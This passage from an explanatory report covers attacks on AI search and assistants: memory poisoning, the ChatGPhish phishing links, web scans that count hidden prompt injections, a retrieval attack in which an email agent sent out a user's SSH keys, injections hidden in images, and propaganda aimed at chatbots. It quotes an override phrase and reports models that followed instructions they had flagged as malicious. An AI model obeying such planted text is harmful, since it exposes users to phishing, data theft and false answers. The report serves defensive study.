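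Experts told Germain that very basic tricks that no longer fooled ordinary search engines were working again on AI answers. Luo and colleagues argued that AI search often takes less effort to deceive, because the attacker does not need to build a convincing website. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from a direct comparison. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much effort it would take to fool Google's ordinary results with the same pages.

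A scammer's page that supplied a fake phone number to an AI Overview may also have appeared among the links below it, so some people might have called the number even without the AI answer. To measure how much harm the AI answer adds, researchers would need to have two groups run the same searches, one with the AI answer and one without, and compare how many people in each group chose the fake number.

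## Hidden instructions in web pages, links and assistant memory

The hot-dog article and the scam phone numbers misled AI search with claims alone. An attacker can also hide instructions for the model where users are unlikely to look. By early 2026, ordinary businesses were doing this to promote themselves.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. Clicking it opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a request for a summary already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding an instruction to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend them first. Microsoft called this AI recommendation poisoning. It is a form of memory poisoning, in which an outsider gets an unauthorised instruction or a false fact into an assistant's memory.

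The buttons work because a web address can carry extra text after a question mark. A link can use this to open a search engine with the search already typed, and most major assistants accept a prompt in the same way. Users can see the whole address, including the added request, by holding the pointer over the button, but long addresses are easy to ignore. Microsoft says in one passage that the prompt fills the assistant's input box and in another that it runs automatically, so users may not always get a chance to read it first.

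The model then receives the company's words as the user's own message. The method falls somewhere between a direct and an indirect attack, because the company wrote the text but the user submitted it.

It also gets around a common protection, which is to separate the user's instructions from outside content. Microsoft says Copilot's safeguards include this separation, but it helps little when the outside content arrives as an instruction from the user. A filter that looks for suspicious wording could still catch such an instruction.

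### How a saved memory affects later answers

Many assistants can save short notes about a user, such as a preference for formal replies or the name of a current project. Typically, the software stores each note as text and adds it to the model's input in later conversations, along with the system prompt, without changing the model itself. If someone other than the user plants a note that calls a financial blog the best source on cryptocurrency, that note will be in the model's input when the user asks about the topic, and nothing in the note will show that the user didn't write it.

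Microsoft illustrated the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one because of a button the finance chief clicked on a blog weeks earlier. After that long, few people would connect the recommendation with the click.

A poisoned memory affects only one person's account, while a planted page can mislead anyone whose question leads the assistant to it. But the memory can influence many of that person's conversations, and it stays until someone or the operator's software deletes it. Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, but people who don't suspect a problem have little reason to look.

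Many of the websites using these buttons also host comments or forums. Microsoft warned that an assistant told to trust a whole site might also trust anything a stranger posts there. That seems plausible, but Microsoft did not report testing it.

### Attempts, not changed answers

Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found about 50 different prompts ("over 50" in its summary) aimed at assistants' memories, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies included health services, financial sites, law firms, recipe sites and one seller of security products. Microsoft said all of them were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Most of the examples it printed were instructions to treat a site as a trusted source, but the most aggressive prompts were meant to save an entire sales pitch in the assistant's memory.

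Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools. One of them, CiteMET, supplies ready-made code for the buttons, so a company can add them without knowing much about language models. Sellers of such tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures are for attempts. Microsoft counted distinct prompts and did not say how many copies of each link it saw or how many people clicked the links. The sample may also have missed many companies, because the technique mainly uses buttons on web pages and Microsoft looked at email.

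An attempt changes an answer only if the user clicks the button, the assistant saves the note, the user later asks about a relevant subject, and the note affects the reply. Microsoft demonstrated the first two steps with a fictional website, which an assistant then listed in its memory as a trusted source. Microsoft's stories about a business owner who loses the company's reserves and a parent who gets bad advice about a game are hypothetical.

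Microsoft also said that the attempts' success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, so it has reasons to present its own product as protected and the wider threat as serious. The prompts are good evidence that companies tried to change assistants' recommendations, but they do not show how many recommendations changed.

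### ChatGPhish: a phishing link inside a summary

Memory poisoning benefits attackers slowly, if at all. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, described an attack that takes effect as soon as someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page.

ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, links and images in plain text. A program called a renderer converts this into what the user sees. Andi Ahmeti, the researcher who found the flaw, reported that the renderer also converted Markdown that came from the summarised page. It made the page's links clickable and loaded its images automatically, with no label to show that they came from someone other than OpenAI.

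In the main demonstration, Ahmeti added text to the description of a software project on GitHub, then opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. The added text was worded as a rule about the layout of the answer, so the model could follow it and still do what the user had asked. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project, then added a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account. The link beside the notice led to a site outside OpenAI's control.

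Ahmeti got the same result with an ordinary web page about Kosovo, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. Permiso also said Firefox was not at fault, because the browser only passed the page's contents to ChatGPT.

A second version put a QR code in the answer. A person who scans it opens the site on a phone, where the computer's protections don't apply. These protections include previews of a link's address, lists of blocked sites and password managers that refuse to fill in a password on an unfamiliar site.

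Another version needed no action from the user beyond asking for a summary. Each time the answer appeared, the browser fetched an image from a server that an attacker could control. The server could record the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time. Permiso suggested that an attacker could use this information to confirm that a particular target had read a page through ChatGPT, and then plan a further attack.

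The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the way ChatGPT presented the result was more notable than the prompt injection itself. Permiso had already shown in March that a specially written email could influence a summary by Microsoft's Copilot. The Hacker News also described a flaw in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent. Hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article could produce a summary that misled the user into approving an authorisation step. BrowserOS has fixed that flaw.

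### OpenAI's response

Permiso reported the ChatGPT problem on April 29 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles reports of security flaws. OpenAI replied the next day that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem. On May 1, Permiso sent a revised report with more steps and screenshots. OpenAI first marked this version "not applicable" and later called it a duplicate of an earlier report.

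Permiso also claimed in the title of its first report that the flaw led to cross-site scripting, a serious attack that runs an attacker's code inside another website. It dropped this claim from the revised title, and the published research describes only links, images and misleading text. The original claim may have made the report harder to assess, although OpenAI's stated objection was the lack of detail.

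Permiso asked on May 7 to discuss the wider impact. According to Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), a Russian news report, Ahmeti got no answer after asking how the finding differed from the earlier one, and the flaw was still open when Permiso published. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment for its article *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), which still included no reply in late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the flaw since May.

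The "duplicate" label suggests that someone had already reported a similar problem to OpenAI, but it does not show whether OpenAI considered the problem serious. Permiso's screenshots are convincing evidence that the attack could work, but Permiso did not publish a success rate or identify any victims.

Part of the solution could be independent of the model, like the address check that failed at Meta. The renderer could refuse to load images from unknown servers and label any link taken from a summarised page. Blocking all such links would inconvenience users more, because they use AI search partly to find pages worth visiting.

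### How common hidden instructions are

Demonstrations don't show how often people put such instructions on real websites. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Giancarlo Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations of "ignore your earlier instructions". The phrases matched 27,860 passages in the archive. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The team grouped similar matches, reviewed them and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

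That is about one page in 124,000. The pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or one in 87,000, so a typical web search is very unlikely to retrieve one of these pages by chance. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, though some categories, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even among popular sites.

The researchers found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They searched these services only for pages that matched their phrases, so these examples help describe the injections but not estimate how common they are.

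About 70% of the injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical details a server sends with the page, or in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as code comments. Headers alone accounted for just over half. A system that reduces a page to its text would normally discard the headers, so many of these instructions probably never reach the model in an AI search product.

Others were in the main part of the page, but people had hidden them by making the text tiny, matching its colour to the background or covering it with something else. When the team tried to load these pages in January 2026, only 236 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements were visible. More than a third of the 4,608 had disappeared or were on pages that no longer loaded.

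The instructions often stayed in place for a long time. The researchers found copies from a year earlier for some of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

### Who writes them, and why

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators introduced about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% came from people who supplied content to a larger platform, for example by posting a job advertisement. Comments and other contributions from ordinary users accounted for less than 2%.

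Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt AI systems or degrade their output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
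| Improve the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these prompts seem to target bots that collect data, not people who use AI search. The most common one was an instruction to return random numbers. A website owner might add it to spoil the results of a company that copies the site without permission. The researchers classed such prompts as offensive because they are meant to corrupt a system's output, but the owner may well see them as self-defence.

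The reputation group is more relevant to AI search. One host had 540 pages, each described as the authoritative source on its subject, with an instruction to the model not to trust any others. The host's aim was similar to that of the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but it put its instructions in the page instead of the assistant's memory. In 48 cases, job applicants had tried the same approach on automated recruitment systems.

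The number of hosts also overstates the number of people involved. About half the hosts carried the same instruction, which told the model to keep returning a fixed text. These hosts may belong to a single operator or use the same software. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a filter that recognised those templates would catch nearly all the cases in this collection.

The team's search could find only wording similar to its list, so it would miss most prompts in other languages, unfamiliar phrasing and instructions in pictures. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents and gives other visitors a clean page. The researchers therefore describe their count of injections on the web as a lower bound.

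### Google's scan

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It first looked for familiar phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the results.

Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions to keep AI agents away. One website tried to send agents to a page that would never finish loading. Some instructions were meant to be helpful, such as those asking an AI system to add relevant context to its summary. Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious, and most of those looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google found little sign that criminals were using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

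Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so this could mean an increase from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The comparison covers only three months, and the crawls vary from month to month. The increase is worth monitoring, but it is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

The security company Forcepoint also published research on hidden instructions in April. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. That is reasonable, especially since Microsoft had found such tools for the summary buttons, but website owners can also copy one another's prompts.

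Google and Khodayari's team both found mostly crude instructions and very few serious attempts to steal data. Both searched editions of the Common Crawl archive, which leaves out most social media, including X and Facebook, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Neither scan can therefore show how often people try to manipulate Grok through posts on X. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study.

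### Whether the model obeys

A hidden instruction on a web page can affect an AI search answer only if the system retrieves the page and the model then follows the instruction, so the chance of success is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model follows the instruction once it has the page. If a system retrieves the page for 5% of the relevant questions and the model follows the instruction in 4% of those cases, the attack affects 0.2% of the answers to the relevant questions.

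Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would follow injected instructions, using 100 different injections from their collection. They gave each model every affected page in four forms and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 attempts. Researchers read each response to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed with an error |
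|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest form. According to the researchers, this is because HTML code shows the model when a passage is in a comment or hidden by a style. Once software strips the code, the passage looks like any other sentence on the page.

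The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because those versions were often too long for the model, which then failed to produce a usable summary and so could not follow the hidden instructions. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it rarely caused errors, and its rate was still less than a third of the rate for plain text. Part of that difference could arise if the snapshots left out some of the hidden text.

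Smaller models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the plain-text injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all four forms, the closed-source models, which included OpenAI's GPT models, followed the injection in 5 of 800 attempts. They pointed it out about a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% for the smaller models.

In six cases, a model identified the injected instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. Some of these models warned the user about the page but still gave the output specified in the injection.

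These rates apply to the prompts people were putting on websites. About 99% of those prompts tried to replace the model's task with a different one, which a model can easily recognise as suspicious when the user has asked for a summary. Ahmeti's text left the task in place and added something to the end. The low rates are therefore reassuring about the injections already on the web, but a careful attacker could succeed much more often.

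The experiment also tested only summaries of single pages. A commercial AI search product usually combines several sources and may filter pages before the model reads them. An agent that can act on what it reads poses a different risk, which a test of summaries cannot measure.

### Whether the system retrieves the page

In AI search, an attacker's page has to compete with everything else on the subject to be retrieved. Some attacks avoid this problem. In ChatGPhish, the user has already opened the page, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons put the instruction straight into the conversation.

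Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied systems that select documents with an embedding model. This kind of model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings usually get similar vectors. The system does this for the user's question and for every document, then compares them. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors *u* and *v* is

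sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the experiments, the system passed the five highest-scoring documents to the language model.

The researchers first added ordinary malicious instructions to 11 standard document collections, one of which contained 8.8 million passages. The system never retrieved the instructions in response to natural questions. This makes sense because a command to steal a password file has little in common with a question about travel expenses, and many genuine documents cover that topic.

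Earlier experiments had often avoided this difficulty. Some put the attack in the most recent email and had the user ask about the most recent email. Others used a collection in which the malicious text was the only document of its kind. Such tests can show whether a model obeys a malicious instruction, but they provide little evidence about whether the instruction would reach the model in the first place.

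To get past this barrier, Chang and colleagues divided the malicious document into two parts. One contains the instruction. The other, a short string of tokens at the beginning, serves only to make the whole document score highly for a chosen question.

They found this string by trial and error, using the cross-entropy method. A program generates many random strings, places each one before the instruction and uses the embedding model to compute the resulting vector. It keeps the strings whose vectors are closest to that of the target question and makes their tokens more likely in the next batch. After several rounds, the program uses the best string it has found. The attacker needs access to the embedding model but does not need to know how it works internally or what other documents the collection contains.

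A string of as few as ten tokens was enough for the attack to work. The system retrieved the malicious document nearly 100% of the time across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. With OpenAI's embedding models, finding a string cost as little as $0.21 per question. An older trick, repeating the user's question in the malicious document, was much less effective. The researchers also tested several existing defences, but modified versions of the attack could get around them.

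The attacker has to choose the target question in advance and search for a new string for each question. The attacker also needs access to the embedding model. OpenAI sells access to its models, but a search company may use a private one. Public search engines rank pages by more than similarity of meaning, including links from other sites, so the near-perfect rate does not apply directly to Google Search. It is more relevant to assistants that search a company's documents or a person's inbox.

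Email is especially exposed because anyone who knows an address can add a message to the collection an assistant searches. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues placed a single malicious email among many legitimate messages on the same subject. A user then asked the assistant, a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, an ordinary question about that subject. The assistant retrieved the email and ran code that sent out the user's SSH keys, files that can give access to other computers. The attack worked in about 80% of trials.

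Newer models may resist the same instruction more often. But the result from Chang's team is far above the few per cent that Khodayari and colleagues measured, partly because Chang's team designed its attack for a particular system instead of testing instructions that people had left on web pages. The agents' permission to run code also made the consequences much worse than a strange summary.

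## Images as carriers of attacks on multimodal search and assistants

The scans for hidden instructions on the web looked for text, but people also search with photographs, and assistants examine pictures that strangers post online. An attacker can write words on a picture, hide words in it that become legible only when software shrinks it, or change what it shows without adding words.

It is hard to tell how many people search with images. Mohan's figure of more than one in six US searches combines images with voice, so the share for images alone could be much smaller. The figure also appeared in a list of facts about AI Mode, so it may not cover ordinary Google searches. Mohan added that image searches were growing by more than 40% a month. At that rate they would multiply by about 57 in a year (1.4<sup>12</sup> ≈ 57), so the growth rate probably describes a short period.

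### From a photograph to a search query

Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks an assistant what it is. An image encoder converts the photograph into vectors that the model can process. The model can then describe the mushroom in words and search for those words. It can also send the photograph itself to an image search engine, which finds similar pictures and the pages they appear on. *DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes a research model that can submit the user's original picture to Google's image search at most once per question.

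Because the answer depends on what this search finds, a poor photograph can lead to a wrong answer without any attacker. *Fix Before Search* (2026) includes a test of 25 questions about pictures, in which Google Lens, Google's visual search tool, supplied the background text. The system answered 14 questions correctly with the original pictures, 10 with cropped copies and 3 with watermarked ones. In such a small sample, the drop for cropping could be due to chance, but the drop for watermarks is too large to be explained that way.

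### From an online picture to evidence

A typed question can also retrieve pictures. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, describe two common methods. In one, a model writes a caption for every picture in advance, and the system compares the question with the captions. In the other, a text encoder and an image encoder produce vectors that the system can compare directly, so the word "rooster" gets a vector close to those of rooster photographs. For a question *q*, a picture *I* and its caption *c*, the two scores are

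sim(*T*(*q*), *T*(*c*)) and sim(*T*(*q*), *V*(*I*)),

where *T* converts text into a vector, *V* converts a picture, and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity.

Either way, the model receives the highest-scoring pictures and uses them to answer the question. Pictures can work better than text, because a photograph may show something that nobody has written down, such as whether a certain bird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide.

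### Words written on a picture

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) added written instructions to photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and sent the altered images to GPT-4-turbo. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave their preset output instead of describing the photograph. With bright purple letters in the middle of the picture, their 12 instructions succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time.

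Anyone would notice such letters, so the researchers tried to make them less obvious. Smaller text was unreliable. None of 800 attempts worked at the smallest size, and 303 of 800 (38%) worked at the largest size in that test.

Matching the text to the background worked better. Software divided each photograph into regions and chose a large, uniform one, such as a stretch of pavement. The researchers wrote the instruction there in a slightly brighter shade of the region's average colour. This succeeded 41% of the time, or 64% when the text also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them. Without the extra brightness, the longer text succeeded only 18% of the time. Blending each letter into the background pixel by pixel never succeeded more than 10% of the time, because the model often could not read the text.

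The 64% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attack. GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, and the researchers sent it each photograph without a question, so the hidden text did not compete with a user's request. They also did not report testing whether people noticed the text.

Newer models have followed such instructions too. In July, the security company DeepKeep (2026) described an attack that put near-invisible text in an image in a public code repository. When a developer asked an AI model to build something using the repository, the model also read the image. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page, and the model added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. DeepKeep said that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible to varying degrees.

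DeepKeep also found that slanted or distorted letters could get past filters based on optical character recognition (software that extracts text from pictures) while remaining readable to the AI models. The company, which sells AI security products, overstated how new the subject was in its press release. It said there was little more than a single academic paper on this kind of attack, but Nagaraja and colleagues cite about a dozen on attacks that use images.

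### Words that appear when the picture shrinks

Many products shrink large pictures before the model receives them. The software replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with one pixel, often by taking a weighted average. In the grid below, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
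| Row 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 3 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Row 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The grid has four blocks of two by two pixels, each with an average brightness of 35. If the pixels are tiny, a person sees a fairly even dark grey.

If the software gives the top-left pixel of each block a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, the top-left block becomes 0.7 × 80 + 0.1 × (20 + 20 + 20) = 62. The block beside it becomes 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × (40 + 40 + 40) = 26. The shrunken picture has 62 and 26 in its top row and 26 and 62 in its bottom row, so the lighter pixels form a diagonal. With equal weights, all four pixels would be 35 and there would be no pattern. Across thousands of blocks, an attacker can arrange the light and dark pixels into letters.

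A common method called bicubic interpolation works on the same principle but calculates each new pixel from 16 original ones. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes how its researchers adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels in the dark parts of a picture. When software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red, and black letters became visible against it. Programs shrink images differently, so the researchers identified each product's method with test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

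The attack worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. It also worked on Genspark, another company's AI product, and on the Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that people control by typing commands. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so users could not see the version the model had received.

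In the most serious demonstration, a picture uploaded to the Gemini CLI caused it to email the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker. The attack required a connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, and a setting that approved all the connected tools' actions without asking the user, who therefore had no chance to stop the email. Trail of Bits said the default configuration for the Zapier connection turned this setting on.

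Trail of Bits advised companies to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model receives. Its main recommendation was to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This would also help against attacks that use visible text.

Zeeshan and Satti later reported in *Chameleon* (2025) that an adaptive version of the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for non-adaptive versions.

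Shrinking an image with equal pixel weights can also reveal words that fine texture hides at full size. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work instructions into textures such as woven fabric and dense leaves. They counted an attack as successful if a model missed the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but could read it in a smaller copy. They tested 300 pictures on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash.

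| Size of the smaller copy, in pixels | Average success |
|---|---:|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

A 64 × 64 pixel picture is about the size of an icon. Zhao and colleagues chose this size as a stress test and did not assume that real products shrink pictures that far. They also did not claim that people would miss the words at full size.

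The models usually did not follow the hidden instructions they could read. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages used by two agents, Gemini-3-Flash detected the hidden instruction in 68% of cases but took a related harmful action in only 4%, or about 12 of 300. It did so in about 7 cases with the comparison pictures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 11 cases for the pictures containing instructions and 5 for the comparison pictures.

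Blurring or compressing the pictures gave almost no protection. A detector that compared what a model could read in each picture at several sizes reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 harmless pictures. But it had to examine each picture ten times, which could be expensive for a search engine.

### Pictures edited to support a false answer

An attacker can edit the evidence in an image instead of adding instructions. Suppose someone changes the number of toes in a photograph of a rooster and publishes the edited version. An automatic caption will probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so the caption is still accurate and the system can still find the picture. The change matters only when a user asks how many toes a rooster has and the model uses the image itself to answer.

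To test this idea, Liang and colleagues took questions that a photograph could answer and chose a false answer to each. One AI model planned a small edit that would make the false answer look right, and an image editor carried it out. The first model then checked the results and approved 4,416 edited pictures, 73% of those attempted.

The researchers selected 1,260 of these and added them to collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs. In the largest collections, the system retrieved the edited picture and gave the false answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the model, the collection and the retrieval method. The same model approved the pictures and judged the answers, so any mistakes it made in reading the pictures could have affected both steps.

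When a model could answer a question correctly without a picture, adding the edited picture led it to give the false answer 62.4% of the time on average. Colour changes succeeded most often, at 86.9% across all questions, while changes to the number of objects succeeded 58% of the time. Software for detecting doctored images caught fewer than 4% of a sample of the pictures, and checks on their captions blocked about 23%.

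When the model received three pictures instead of one, the success rate fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%. The extra pictures came from a general collection and probably had little to do with the question, so two genuine photographs of a rooster's feet might have lowered the rate much more.

In live web search, an edited picture would also compete with vastly more pictures than in this experiment, many of them on the same subject. Retrieval was less reliable in the larger collections. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the system found the edited picture 92.8% of the time among 1,000 COCO photographs and 79.8% among 30,000. The models also saw none of the text that would surround a picture on a web page. Like planted text, an edited picture is therefore more likely to work in a data void, such as a search about an obscure product or a rare species.

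### Photographs that mislead only the model

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misinterprets them. The paper's changes are much harder to see than a rooster's extra toe, which a person can spot by looking closely.

The researchers began with an ordinary photograph and a target, which could be another picture or a phrase. They repeatedly adjusted the photograph's pixels to bring its vector closer to the target's, using several publicly available encoders. In symbols, they looked for a picture *x* that gave the highest total of

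sim(*f*(*x*), *f*(*target*))

over all the encoders *f*. In most tests, no colour value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered photographs also misled commercial models whose encoders the researchers could not inspect, probably because different encoders learn to represent pictures in similar ways.

In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of historical events, including the Moon landing, to make models associate them with the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models, five times about each picture, whether it was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 did so 97.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%. These results are a little ambiguous because the researchers really had altered the files. A model that says a picture looks altered is partly right, even if the user wrongly concludes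 that the event never happened.

In a less ambiguous test, the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of six models said in every trial that it was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The test allowed changes to the image four times as large as usual. Pictures with prominent text are harder to disguise, probably because models can read the words.

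The team also tested products that people use, including Grok on X. Grok supported a recommendation to eat foraged mushrooms when shown a photograph of a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, that had been altered so that Grok would identify it as an edible oyster mushroom. Another image showed a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered so that Grok would identify it as a photograph of Elon Musk. When the researchers asked who it was, Grok named Musk. It never said that Musk had died, but anyone reading its reply beneath the headline would have thought he had. When they asked more directly about the death, Grok rejected the story because it found nothing to support it.

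Image search engines made similar mistakes. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. Google, Bing and Yandex returned only generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy. An assistant that checks a suspicious photograph with an image search may therefore get a second wrong answer from the same alteration. These were individual examples and do not show how often the search engines fail.

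In a larger test with ten famous people, hiding someone's identity was easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Across 90 altered photographs, four models failed to name the real person 84% to 96% of the time, but named the intended substitute only 22% to 54% of the time. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both refused to identify people.

### Evidence of use outside research

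Researchers carried out all the image attacks described here, and none of their publications reports a victim or a criminal campaign. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used such attacks in public, because the scans of Common Crawl did not cover images. An altered photograph with no instruction would be even harder to find, because it has no telltale wording.

Zhang and colleagues submitted altered photographs to live search engines as queries. None of these studies put such an image on a website to see whether AI search would find it and use it to answer someone else's question, so the success rates don't account for the chance that live search would retrieve the image. Websites may also resize or compress uploaded images, which could ruin a pattern that depends on exact pixel values.

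Posting on X avoids the problem of ranking, because an attacker can put a picture in a thread and tag Grok directly.

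## The Pravda network: propaganda sites and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It has no connection with the Russian newspaper Pravda. One false article about hot dogs was enough to fool AI search because nobody else had written on the subject, but the network has published millions of articles, many of them about the war in Ukraine, which news organisations cover every day. Some researchers believe its operators are trying to influence chatbots by flooding the web with text that language models will learn from or retrieve, a tactic they call LLM grooming. Others think chatbots repeat the network's claims mainly when they can't find better sources.

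### Who runs it and how much it publishes

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It attributed the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025. Shevchenko once worked for a state IT company that served Crimea's occupation administration, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report. That job links him to the Russian authorities but does not show who pays for the network or chooses its material.

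The network has more than 150 websites and publishes in more than 80 languages, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Software copies posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them and publishes them. In February 2026, about 20 of the sites carried a story that President Zelenskyy had described the front line as "catastrophic" in a call with Belgium's prime minister. The story came from a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment, and DFRLab concluded that the call probably never happened.

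Estimates of the network's output are rough. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives a total of 5,089,708 by August 8, 2025. At 3.6 million a year, the network would have published about 5.8 million between the start of 2024 and that date alone, so the first estimate may be too high, or output may have slowed. The German site seems to have slowed. Volný reports that it published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or over 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

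### Signs that the articles are meant for AI

Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles on the network's German site and concluded that they were meant mainly for chatbots. Many contained translation mistakes that would put off a human reader. The American Sunlight Project was more cautious, writing that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models.

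NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, calls the effort deliberate. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". But nobody has shown that Dougan runs the Pravda network, so his remark is weak evidence of its operators' intentions.

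Another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to leaked documents described in Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The agency is under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents are good evidence that people working for the Kremlin want to influence chatbots, but not that they have succeeded.

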